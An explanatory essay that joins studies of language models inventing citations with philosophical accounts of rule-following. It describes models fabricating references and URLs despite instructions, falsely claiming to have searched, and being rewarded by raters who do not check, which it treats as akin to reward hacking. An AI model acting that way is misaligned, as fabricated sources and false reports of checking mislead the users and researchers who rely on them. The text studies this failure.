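# Rule-following in humans and language models: the instruction not to invent sources

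## What the instruction asks and how a language model answers it

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Students, doctors and researchers use chatbots that run on such models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to find literature. The chatbots sometimes cite works that do not exist, so users often tell them to cite no source if they cannot find a real one. This instruction, called the source rule here, raises an old philosophical question, because a person can do what a rule requires either by following the rule or for some unrelated reason. It is disputed which of these a language model does, and whether the distinction applies to it at all.

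Suppose a user asks a chatbot for three papers on how road salt affects the moss on old stone walls, and adds an instruction not to invent sources. The reply lists three references, each with authors, a title, a journal, a year and page numbers. The user checks them and finds that two exist, but no catalogue or search engine has any record of the third.

Two cases show that a clear condition in a request does not by itself prevent a language model from inventing sources or facts. In the OpenAI forum post *Hallucinated URLs + Fake Article Titles in Web Mode Despite Verification Requests*, a user reports asking GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for links to support a factual claim. Web browsing was on, and the user added "Only provide links you have verified", but got broken pages, untraceable titles and real domain names with invented paths. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues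 (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Neither case shows how often this happens.

### Four demands in one sentence

A person who follows the instruction not to invent sources has to look for a source, check whether it exists, and leave the citation out if they judge that the search has failed.

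Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, describes the familiar process of looking up a source. A researcher with a fragment such as "Devlin paper from 2018" opens a bibliographic database, types in the fragment, picks the right record from the results, copies it, and starts again with the next fragment.

Testing takes more care because an invented reference can look just like a real one. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 24,518 responses from 26 models by searching for each title in four indexes and reviewing every near match by hand. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) compared generated citations with two scholarly databases and labelled partial matches "unresolved". When they checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were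 invented, 4 were real, and 15 remained unresolved.

Judging that a search has failed is harder still, because a miss is informative only if the catalogue would have included the work. The academic indexes do not cover American court opinions, so Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, checked legal citations against CourtListener, a database of those opinions, and even there first recorded a miss as unverifiable rather than fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of reference lists in computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated only after repeated manual searches have failed. The source rule sets no such standard, so whoever receives it must decide how many places to look and when to give up.

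Only the fourth demand concerns the writing itself, and it is met by leaving something out. The other three involve checking catalogues and records, which may not show in the text. A reply with two references instead of three reads the same whether someone spent an afternoon looking for the third or nobody looked.

### From text to the next piece of text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones, by giving each possible next word a probability. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. An answer comes about like this:

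1. The software joins the user's request and any earlier text into one string, the context, and cuts it into tokens.
2. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a neural network, whose adjustable values (its parameters) training has already set.
3. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token.
4. The software picks one: the most probable, or sometimes a less probable one, depending on a setting called temperature.
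5. It adds that token to the end of the context and runs the network again. The loop stops when the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response.

When the reply to the moss request has begun its third reference, the network gives high probability to some surnames. The chosen surname becomes part of the context and shifts the probabilities for the title, and the title then shifts those for the journal and year. If a real reference appeared often enough in the training text, the network can reproduce it word for word. The same steps can also produce a string that has the form of a reference but matches no paper, and none of them involves checking a catalogue. Whether the activity inside the network differs between the two cases is a separate, empirical question.

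The loop describes how the program outputs text, but not what the network computes in step 2, so it would be hasty to conclude that the program is "merely autocomplete". Kalai and colleagues object that, from a statistical point of view, producing text one word at a time is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker, who does the same.

### What post-training adds

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, continues a prompt without necessarily responding to it. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT in which the model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

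Post-training turns such a program into an assistant, usually in several stages. In instruction tuning, the model repeats the earlier prediction exercise on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, and makes the response that human or automatic raters chose more probable and the other less probable. A further stage rewards responses that pass a check by a program, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or whether a text has the required length and keywords.

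These stages can work for the source rule or against it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce one preference pair for the question "What is malaria?" in which the chosen response quotes a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That preference is sensible for malaria, but it would favour the wrong answer to a question for which no source exists. In another pair from the same dataset, the chosen response opens with "I don't really know", so one cannot tell from single examples which tendency is stronger.

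Post-training clearly makes models cite more often. Naboulsi ran the same questions through several versions of the same models, from base model to finished assistant. For one family, OLMo-2, about 5 percent of the base model's responses contained a citation, compared with 76 percent for the final release. The wording of the request also matters. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put topical questions to ten commercial models without asking for references, and a deliberately strict parser found no formal citation in any of the 3,030 responses. In the moss exchange, the words "three papers" therefore make references likely, and the source rule has to make them unlikely again under one condition.

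The rule can come from the developer as well as the user. Most chatbots have a system prompt, which the developer writes and the software places before the user's messages without showing it to the user. It can be one line about being a helpful assistant or, as with Claude, thousands of tokens. A company that offers a research assistant could include the rule against inventing sources there. Whether the rule is in the system prompt or the user's message, it enters the network as tokens in the context and changes no parameters. Its effect lasts only while it stays in the context, whereas the effects of training persist across conversations.

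### Answering with and without search

In closed-book answering, the model can use only the context and what training left in its parameters. Researchers sometimes impose this condition on purpose. In the neurocritical care study *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten recent references on each of ten topics, from training data only. The word "find" in the source rule doesn't apply in its ordinary sense here, because there is no collection to search.

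Citation errors are more likely when the subject is narrow. Kalai and colleagues separate facts that follow a learnable pattern, such as spelling, from arbitrary ones, such as birthdays. They derive that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. The page numbers of a little-read article about moss are arbitrary in this sense.

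A model with search runs the same loop, but the text it generates can include a search command. Another program carries out the command, and the results go into the context for the next round. Jurafsky and Martin print a trace in which a search for "Front Row" returned a message that no such page existed, along with a list of similar titles. The model's next output was a search for "Front Row (software)". Because the result of a failed search is also added to the context, the rest of the answer can depend on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a related method that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the system fetches relevant documents and the model answers from them.

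RPI Library's *I can’t find the citations that ChatGPT gave me* tells students that made-up citations have become less of a problem since the major models gained web search, but that a citation can still be wrong. One reason is that the model usually still writes out the reference token by token after the search. Szeider tested an agent with web access that changed the author name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked for web addresses that do not open and have no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. A dead link alone is weak evidence that an address was made up, since real pages disappear. All ten search-equipped systems in their main comparison produced addresses that failed both checks, at rates between 3 and 13 percent.

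### What counts as a fabricated citation

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. Many researchers call it a hallucinated reference, because "hallucination" is the general term for false output from a language model. Neither "fabricated" nor "hallucinated" implies an intent to deceive here.

Citing a real work with a wrong detail is different from inventing a source, and so is citing a real work that does not support the claim. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, a study of answers about disease statistics, has examples of all three faults. One response cited a real government report on the nerve disease ALS with the wrong year and pages. Another was asked how common high blood pressure was in 2019 and cited a real Mayo Clinic page about the condition that was not directly relevant to the question. A third cited a fabricated article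 in the journal *Neurology*, giving a real volume and issue but pages that do not exist and an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper.

Researchers disagree about how to classify references that mix true and false details. Naboulsi treats a wrong year or journal as a slip, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, reasoning that no such work exists. Topaz and colleagues accept a reference as verifiable if its title and identifier lead to the same paper, even if the author list is wrong, as it was in nearly half of the references they accepted. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, is stricter and requires all the essential details to match a single record. The same reference can therefore count as fabricated in one study and real in another, so fabrication rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

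### Four outcomes, three answers

Each of the three references in the moss exchange can turn out in one of four ways.

| Outcome | What happens | Fits the source rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Checked source | A search returns the record of a real paper, and the reply cites it | Yes |
| Recalled source | The reply cites a real paper from the model's parameters, with no lookup | Yes |
| Invented source | The reply cites a paper that does not exist | No |
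| Admission | The reply cites nothing and informs the user that no source turned up | Yes |

A recalled source is an awkward case because citing a real paper doesn't break the rule, even though nobody looked it up. Readers can't tell it from a checked source on the page. Topaz and colleagues tested their models without web search, so every correct reference in their results was recalled, and the researchers checked the references afterwards.

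A closed-book model can follow the instruction not to invent sources and still output a false statement, such as "I searched and found nothing" when no search took place. Two of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested declined a good share of requests with the more careful explanation that they could not supply reliable bibliographic information.

People who watch such exchanges give three accounts of them. The first is that the model follows the source rule, leaving a citation out because of the rule, much as a careful person would. The second is that the model's output at most fits the rule, because training has made rule-conforming text probable, but the rule does not guide the output as it guides a person. The third is that the question is badly put. "Following" may bundle together abilities that a model has in part, so that neither yes nor no is right, or it may presuppose an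 agent where there is none. Jurafsky and Martin lean towards the worry about agency when they warn that words like "understand" and "intend" imply something incorrect about the agency of language models, though they keep "learn" and "forget" as convenient shorthand. What would count as evidence for any of the three accounts depends on what "because of the rule" means, and philosophers do not agree on that even for people.

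## The difference between following a rule and fitting it

To act because of a rule, an agent presumably needs some idea of the rule. Kant (1785) wrote in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, better known as the *Groundwork*, that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to the conception of laws (or their "representation", in other translations). A stone falls as the law of gravity describes without any idea of that law. Someone who returns a borrowed book because borrowed things ought to be returned has an idea of the rule and derives the action from it. Kant held that this derivation requires reason, and he called the capacity for it the will.

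By Kant's standard, a model doesn't follow the rule against inventing sources just because the rule is in its context, any more than a statute book follows the laws printed in it. The model has to reason from its idea of the rule to the action, and Kant's formula gives an observer no way to tell when someone else has done this.

### Two grammars for the same sentences

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) distinguishes rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. He imagines two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined modern one, that classify exactly the same sentences as well formed. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the old grammar, boys at another learn it from the modern one, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys because both describe it truly, but each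 guides only the boys who learned from it, because guiding is a matter of cause and effect. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides it, because native speakers did not learn from either book. Quine adds that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

No record of the boys' sentences, however long, would show which grammar guided which boy. One would have to find out which book the school used, or ask a boy why he put a word where he did. Citations raise the same difficulty. One model might leave out a reference whenever it has no real paper to offer, and another whenever the paper was rare in its training text. If neither ever cites a paper that doesn't exist, the source rule fits everything they both write. Yet the second model responds to rarity, and a paper's existence affects what it does only through rarity.

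Noam Chomsky and his followers wanted a category between fitting a rule and being guided by it. They held that native speakers have one particular grammar implicitly in mind, although they cannot state it. Quine did not rule this out, but asked what observable difference it makes whether a speaker unconsciously follows one grammar or another that yields the same sentences. He suggested looking at which transformations and inferences the speaker accepts. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered this criticism, but disagrees with that consensus. Whoever is right about grammar, it is fair to ask Quine's question of anyone who says a language model follows an unstated rule.

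### Patterns that training produces

Wilfrid Sellars had described a different middle case in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954). His example is the dance a honeybee uses to direct other bees to nectar. The turns of the dance form a complex pattern because natural selection favoured bees that danced this way, but the bee has no concept of the pattern and does not intend to complete it. Sellars called such behaviour pattern-governed. In rule-obeying behaviour, the agent must also understand the rule and act with the intention of doing what it requires. Sellars needed the middle case to explain how anyone learns a first language. A child cannot begin by obeying the rules of language, because understanding a rule already takes language, so training has to establish the patterns first.

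A post-trained language model could well be in the bee's position. If human raters or an automatic check rewarded replies that left out doubtful references, the model now leaves them out because such replies accorded with a rule, even if nothing in the network represents the rule. This doesn't make the model obedient in Sellars's sense, but saying that its output "merely fits the rule" fails to distinguish the effect of selection from coincidence. The distinction matters in practice because a trained pattern, unlike a coincidence, will probably recur in conditions like those of training.

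### Why following a rule cannot consist in consulting it

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) undermines the idea that a person differs from the bee by calling the rule to mind, seeing what it demands and doing that. In its example, a pupil has learned to continue number series on orders such as "+2", and the teacher has tested the pupil up to 1000. Beyond that point the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and when the teacher protests, replies that this is going on in the same way. Repeating the explanations would not help, because the pupil naturally takes them to mean "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000" and so on. The pupil could recite the order perfectly, but reciting it would not produce agreement about what it requires at this step.

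Suppose, then, that a further rule specifies how to interpret the first. For example, a researcher who has accepted the rule against inventing sources comes across a talk about moss on old walls that was listed in a conference programme but never published.

1. The researcher has to decide whether the talk is a "real source", and the wording of the rule doesn't settle the matter.
2. An interpretation might settle it: a source is real if a catalogue lists it.
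3. This interpretation is another sentence that the researcher has to apply. Is a conference programme a catalogue?
4. A further interpretation could answer that a catalogue is a list that a library maintains, and then the researcher has to decide what counts as maintaining.
5. If applying a sentence always required interpreting it first, the researcher would never get as far as writing the reference or leaving it out.

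The regress also robs accord and conflict of their meaning, because with some ingenuity one can find an interpretation on which any given action accords with the rule and another on which the same action conflicts with it. Wittgenstein writes that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, not that rules demand nothing. This grasp shows in what people call obeying the rule and going against it in particular cases.

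Wittgenstein's example is a signpost. People react to signposts in the way they have learned to. An imagined objector complains that this explains only how the reaction came about, and Wittgenstein answers that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. The custom also lets him distinguish obeying a rule from thinking that one is obeying it. When he adds "I obey the rule blindly", he means that at some point a person, without being careless, runs out of justifications and simply goes on without choosing between interpretations.

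Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the related doctrine that an activity is clever or skilful only because inner acts of considering propositions accompany it. But people can also consider propositions cleverly or stupidly. If considering them well required a further act of consideration, that act would require another, and nobody could ever do anything intelligently. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the example of an instruction manual. Its reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to turn it, and if this knowledge were itself a set of instructions, the reader would need more instructions for applying those. Ryle therefore called knowing how logically prior to knowing that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he used "knowing that" to mean guiding oneself by recipes and other instructions, and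 "knowing how" to mean the ability to act intelligently without considering them.

Following a rule can't consist in consulting it, because anyone who consults a rule must already be able to act on one. People do consult rules, and a researcher in doubt about the conference talk would do well to reread the instruction. But consulting a rule isn't a quick way to tell people and language models apart. A critic can't dismiss a model because it consults no rule before leaving out a citation, since at some point people also act without consulting one. Some models write out a reminder not to invent sources before they answer, but this doesn't show that they follow the rule. The reminder is another expression of the rule, and it still matters what the model does with it.

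### What remains when interpretation stops

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom rejects regularism, the view that following a rule is nothing more than reacting regularly. That view might seem to follow if the chain of interpretations ends in trained reactions. He also rejects the opposite view, regulism, which puts an explicit rule behind every correct act. Regulism leads to a regress, because applying each rule correctly would require another rule. Against regularism, Brandom argues that any stretch of behaviour shows many regularities at once, a difficulty that Saul Kripke turned into a general paradox about meaning. Someone who cites nine real papers and then an invented one has broken the regularity "cites only real papers" and kept the regularity "cites nine real papers, then an invented one". The behaviour alone doesn't determine which regularity the person was supposed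 to keep, so it doesn't make the tenth citation a mistake.

Brandom's answer is that people treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect long before anyone puts the rule into words. They reward and punish, and in conversation they track what each speaker is committed to and what each is entitled to claim. One objection is that people can also punish wrongly, so explaining what it is to treat something as correct again requires the notion of correctness. Brandom accepts this and does not try to reduce norms to facts about behaviour. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* counts the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, which presents this groundwork, among the least satisfactory parts of the book.

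In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg (2011) starts instead from the individual learner. A child who has learned to count by twos by listening to others reaches 40 and confidently continues with "42". Asked whether she should have said "43", she is puzzled and insists that "42" comes next, though she may be unable to say what the step from 40 to 42 has in common with the step from 38 to 40. Ginsborg takes this reaction at face value, holding that the child regards "42" as appropriate to what came before without deriving this from a rule. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness primitive normativity.

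Ginsborg compares a child who has learned to add two with a parrot that has learned to say "green" when it sees something green. She explains the parrot's word and the child's number in the same way, by training and a natural tendency to continue from it in one way rather than another. The child differs only in taking her response to be appropriate. On this account, following the add-two rule means having the reliable disposition and regarding each step as fitting when one takes it. The second condition is meant to allow for mistakes, which a disposition alone does not. Salt that fails to dissolve in a saturated solution hasn't made a mistake, but a person who forgets to carry and answers 115 to "68 plus 57" has, because 115 is not the answer they were disposed to regard as appropriate.

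Ginsborg concedes that she cannot rule out a more deflating description, on which the child merely has feelings such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019), a reply published in *Mind*, objects among other things that Ginsborg wrongly gives up the idea that understanding an expression guides its use. The objection has some force, because on her account the sense of appropriateness does not explain why the child says "42". That sense shows in the child's surprise and insistence when someone challenges the answer. This evidence is particularly weak for a language model, because its training text includes many people insisting that they are right, so it can produce insistent words whether or not any attitude lies behind them.

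Glüer and Wikforss (2009) defend a much more demanding view in *Es braucht die Regel nicht* ("The rule is not needed"). They hold that people follow a rule only if they intend to follow it, and that people intend this only if the rule is at least part of their reason for acting. This seems right to them for all uncontroversial cases. They reject as too strong the further requirement that people be able to cite the rule as their reason, which they find in the Wittgenstein scholars Gordon Baker, Peter Hacker and Hans-Johann Glock.

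Glüer and Wikforss doubt that speaking a language is itself a case of following rules. If people gave words their meaning by following rules, and following rules required intentions, they would have to be able to think before they had language, which Wittgenstein denied. Crispin Wright avoids this by holding that the most basic rule-following happens without reasons but is still rational, because it involves intentionality and a willingness to accept correction. Glüer and Wikforss reply that actions can meet this description even when no rule is involved, so Wright has no grounds for calling these basic cases rule-following.

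They also answer an argument by Paul Boghossian that threatens all rule-following. If following a rule means inferring from it what to do now, and inferring means following a rule of logic, the regress starts again. Glüer and Wikforss deny that inferring means following a rule of logic. Someone who believes that all ravens are black, and that Bertha is a raven, has a reason to believe that Bertha is black, and need not have accepted any further rule. If they are right, the regress does not undermine Kant's idea of deriving actions from laws.

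*Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game* (Child, 2024) defends the view that speakers do follow rules. For Child, to follow a rule is to use it as a rule. A judge who looks up the penalty for theft uses the statute book differently from an anthropologist who wants to know how a nation treats its thieves, though both may read the same sentence. People can use a rule in this way without being able to state it. Child once read the phrase "cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knew at once that it was wrong, but only later worked out that "cometh" is a singular form. Likewise, a chess player who can't recite the rules may still object that you can't move the bishop like that.

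Child also replies to the worry that blind rule-following is no different from mere conformity. Someone asked why they wrote 1002 after 1000 can answer that the rule "add 2" requires it. If asked why the rule requires that, they soon run out of reasons, but they still have the first one. A parrot or a machine that recited the same numbers would have no such reason, would not be trying to follow the rule, and would have no sense that 1004 was wrong. The machine in this example lacks these things by stipulation, so the example explains what the difference would be but doesn't show that every machine is like the parrot.

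The source rule is an explicit instruction, which limits how much Child's disagreement with Glüer and Wikforss matters here. On both views, a person who reads the rule, accepts it and leaves out a reference for that reason is following a rule. The disagreement is over whether that person also follows rules in using the words "source" and "real".

### Six tests

These philosophers disagree about what following a rule is, but each account implies something one could look for. The six tests below cover most of these things for the source rule.

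1. The output fits the rule. Every reference in the reply is to a real work, or the reply contains no references.
2. The output changes when the condition changes. The same request brings references on a subject that has a literature, and an admission on a subject that has none.
3. The instruction itself makes the difference. Without the source rule, or with an instruction to make up references for a novel, the reply to an otherwise identical request is different.
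4. The agent extends the rule correctly to new cases. The instruction was about papers, but the agent doesn't invent a court opinion or a quotation either. Durt, in *From Calculus to Language Game*, separates rigid from creative rule-following, and argues that the creative kind needs understanding in a sense that the rigid kind does not.
5. The agent detects and corrects its own breaches. It notices an invented reference among its own and withdraws it, without withdrawing the real ones as well.
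6. Others can hold the agent answerable. They can ask for its reasons, object to them and expect it to make good a failure, and the agent can take part in this.

Failing the first test once does not prove that an agent wasn't following the rule. Glüer and Wikforss point out that people can be guided by a rule and still fail to do what it requires, as when a careful researcher misremembers a title.

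A regularist would accept tests 1, 2 and 4 together as sufficient, since they establish a reliable disposition and regularism requires nothing else. Quine would say they establish fit, but to establish guidance he would need test 3, together with knowledge of the rule and the ability to state it. A language model can easily state the rule, because it can repeat an instruction that is in its context. On Quine's definition, most of the argument would then be about cause and effect, and about whether repeating the rule amounts to knowing it.

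Kant, Sellars, and Glüer and Wikforss would all want more than test 3. A dog that sits when its owner says "sit" passes that test, because the command makes the difference, but this doesn't show that the dog has the idea of a rule or takes the command as a reason. Passing the tests could only be evidence of what these philosophers are looking for, which is reasoning from the idea of a law for Kant and an intention to do what the rule requires for the others.

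Test 5 comes closest to what Wright and Child look for. Neither would accept every form of it, since a spelling checker also flags mistakes. Wright would require the agent to already have intentions and beliefs, and Child would require the correction to express a sense of having gone wrong. Ginsborg would combine test 4 with a sense of appropriateness, of which a correction is at best a sign. Brandom would put most weight on test 6, provided that the agent can also hold others to account.

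Wittgenstein's position is the hardest to classify. He mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but cannot say how, asks whether one should say that they do not calculate, and answers only "a family of cases". On this view, no single test would separate following a rule from fitting it, and an agent could resemble a rule-follower in some respects and not in others.

### A real paper that nobody looked up

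Suppose the model cited one of the two real papers in its reply about moss from its parameters, without searching. People can also do this in different ways. One researcher remembers reading the paper and would have left it out if in doubt. Another combines a likely surname, title and journal, and happens to describe a paper that exists. Both write the same reference, and it fits the source rule, but only the first researcher has followed the rule. Neither looked the paper up, but they differ in what they would have written if it had not existed.

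| Test | The recalled paper | What evidence would help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fits the rule | Passes, since the paper exists | None needed |
| 2. Changes with the condition | Doubtful | The same request on subjects with and without a literature |
| 3. Depends on the instruction | Open | Requests that no real source can meet, with and without the rule |
| 4. Extends to new cases | Open | Requests for court opinions, datasets or quotations |
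| 5. Corrects its own breaches | Open | A review of the whole reply that removes only the invented reference |
| 6. Answerable | Disputed | An account of what answerability requires, as well as observations |

The doubt about test 2 comes from the invented reference in the same reply. This is only one case, and a person who meant to follow the rule could also make one mistake in three. Still, it is some evidence that the model would have cited something at the second point in the reply even if no paper had existed.

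Citing a real paper from memory cannot decide Test 3. An agent that follows the source rule perfectly and one that ignores it can both cite a real paper, and removing the instruction need not change what either writes. Their replies are only certain to differ when no source exists. Counting correct references on well-covered subjects can therefore measure how much a model remembers, but it gives little evidence of whether the instruction had any effect.

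A single reference from a human researcher leaves the same gaps, but readers usually fill them with what they know about researchers in general, who have had years of training and would be embarrassed if a colleague could not find the paper. Readers don't have as good a reason to make the same assumptions about a language model, which can recall one paper correctly and invent the next in the same list.

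## Whether finite training or experience can fix which rule is followed

A person learns to add from a limited number of sums, and a language model learns from a limited amount of text, but rules such as "add" and "cite only real works" also cover cases that neither has met. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke set out an argument, based on this gap, that nothing about a person settles which rule they have been following. He was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he endorsed neither the argument nor the answer he found in Wittgenstein.

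### Plus and quus

Suppose someone has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. A friend asks for 68 + 57, and they answer 125. A sceptic objects that they should have said 5, because by "plus" they have always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125. The dispute is over whether this person's word "plus" ever stood for addition. The argument goes like this:

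1. Every sum the person has done so far has the same answer under plus and under quus.
2. If they meant quus, they have to say 5 to go on using the word as before.
3. If they meant plus, some fact about them must make this so, and it must show why 125 is the answer they should give.
4. They may look for this fact anywhere in their past behaviour and inner life, with perfect memory.
5. Suppose they point to a general method: count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the lot. They have only ever counted small heaps, so perhaps "count" meant "quount", which gives different results for large ones. Any further instruction has the same weakness.
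6. If every other candidate fails too, no fact made it true that they meant plus. Then none makes it true now, and the same goes for every other word.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists ten kinds of fact that Kripke considers and rejects as what determines which rule a person follows, including mental images and the workings of calculators. Kripke called the argument's conclusion, that nobody means anything by any word, "insane and intolerable". The argument is therefore mainly useful as a test for theories of rule-following, which have to explain where it goes wrong or how people can live with its conclusion.

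### Two rules for citing

The rule "cite only real works" differs from the rule "cite only works that look real to a reader who does not check". Suppose such a reader approves or rejects references by their appearance.

| Reference | "Only real works" | "Only works that look real" | The reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, looks real | Allowed | Allowed | Approves |
| Invented, looks real | Forbidden | Allowed | Approves |
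| Invented, looks invented | Forbidden | Forbidden | Rejects |
| Real, looks invented | Allowed | Forbidden | Rejects |

The verdicts match the rule about appearances in every row. The reader takes whatever looks real to be real, so to them the two rules seem to agree. A student whose supervisor never looks up a reference gets the same marks whichever rule they follow, and a model gets the same rewards from raters who don't check.

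Looking up the references separates the rule "cite only real works" from the rule "cite anything that looks real", because a convincing invention breaks only the first. Up to this point the problem is an ordinary shortage of evidence. Kripke's problem remains after any amount of checking, because one can always construct another rule that fits every reference checked, such as "cite only real works on the subjects that someone has checked so far, and anything that looks real on the rest". This rule sounds as contrived as quus, but a student who knows which examiners check references, and invents them for the others, comes close to following it.

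### What the agent would do

An obvious reply is that which rule a person follows depends on their dispositions as well as their past. Someone who means plus would have answered 125 if asked, and someone who means quus would have answered 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems with this reply.

A person's dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die. A version of quus that departs from addition only for those numbers fits everything a person would ever say. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though no glass would survive the journey. Paul Boghossian replied that it would be the same glass there, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With that brain they could also beat Magnus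 Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean they have the potential to do so now.

People can also be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry answers 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions determine meaning, they have correctly computed a different function. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only what people stably do in normal situations, when they are sober and rested. The objection is that a sober person could still mean some other function and consistently get it wrong, and it is hard to rule this out without assuming that they mean addition. Finally, what someone is disposed to answer doesn't determine what they should answer.

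Dispositions do separate the two citation rules, because one can ask what an agent would write if no real work existed and nobody was going to check. This is easier to test in a model than in a person, since experimenters can run the same model repeatedly on slightly different requests. But the problem of mistakes affects both. If a model or a scholar cites real papers on well-known subjects and invents them on obscure ones, a purely dispositional account counts this as perfectly following a rule to do just that. Warren's proposal helps more with the scholar, because people know independently what it is to be drunk or exhausted. It isn't clear what would count as an abnormal situation for a model, and a question about an obscure subject is a normal request.

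### The simplest continuation

In 1983, David Lewis accepted the naive answer that adding, unlike quadding, is going on in the same way. He thought quus was less natural to mean because its definition has an extra "otherwise". Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright object that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis best explains their past answers.

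The counterpart in machine learning is inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to extend examples in some ways rather than others. People have such tendencies too, so this reply applies to both, but it may favour different rules for each. To a person, "real" is a simpler idea than "looks real to a reader who does not check". For a network that learns from text, appearance might be easier to pick up, because the text shows the form of a reference but often not whether the work exists. Lewis would not accept this difference, since he holds that naturalness does not depend on the learner. But naturalness in his sense is only a reason to interpret an agent as following the simpler rule, and does not ensure that the agent will act on it.

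### Agreement with other people

Kripke found an answer in Wittgenstein that doesn't require a fact about what Jones means. People may say that Jones means plus when his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. This practice is useful because a customer who asks a grocer for five apples relies on both of them counting alike. A Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth has nobody to disagree with, so whatever seems right to him is right.

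Blackburn objected that appealing to a community only moves the problem from the individual to the group. A community's dispositions are also finite, and whatever seems right to the whole community is right by its own standard, just as whatever seems right to Crusoe is right by his. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued that a practice requires regular action on many occasions but doesn't require many people.

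Kripke's conditions for saying that someone follows a rule don't exclude language models. If a model's references agreed with those of careful researchers, and its mistakes resembled theirs, people would be as justified in saying that it follows the rule against inventing sources as they are in saying so of a new colleague. A wrong year would count as such a mistake, but citing a paper that never existed, complete with page numbers, is more like answering 5 to 68 + 57 in Kripke's example.

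In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models. They argue that other people keep holding a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgments about particular cases. This contrast holds for tests but is weaker for chatbots in daily use, whose users can object at any time. Barman and colleagues also point out that a practice determines which answers count as correct but doesn't explain what ability produces them.

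### Learning that one can be wrong

Philip Pettit agrees that rule-following grows out of dealings with other people, but denies that their agreement makes an answer right. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, he defines following a rule as consciously and intentionally trying to conform to it, knowing that one may fail. Much of the time a person conforms out of habit but is ready to correct mistakes, like a cowboy who strolls behind the herd, ready to turn back a stray. Pettit imagines humanlike creatures who cannot yet follow rules, and describes three practices that would lead them to do so.

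1. They become sensitive to patterns, as a pigeon learns to peck at triangular doors. Pettit grants that the pigeon has beliefs about particular doors, and that a simple robot could have them too. But neither can think about triangularity itself and try to get it right.
2. They act together. To hunt or gather in a group, they have to think about kinds of animals and plants, and they find names for them. Still, if one calls an animal a "tigroo" and another refuses to, they may just walk away, each going by their own sense of the word.
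3. They teach and learn. Teacher and learner assume that they are tracking the same pattern, so when they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. They look for what went wrong, such as distance or colour blindness, and often trust the majority.

For these creatures, the majority's answer is evidence of the right answer but does not determine it, and even a whole generation can be mistaken. Pettit mentions a recent suggestion that people missed the colour violet until human eyesight changed.

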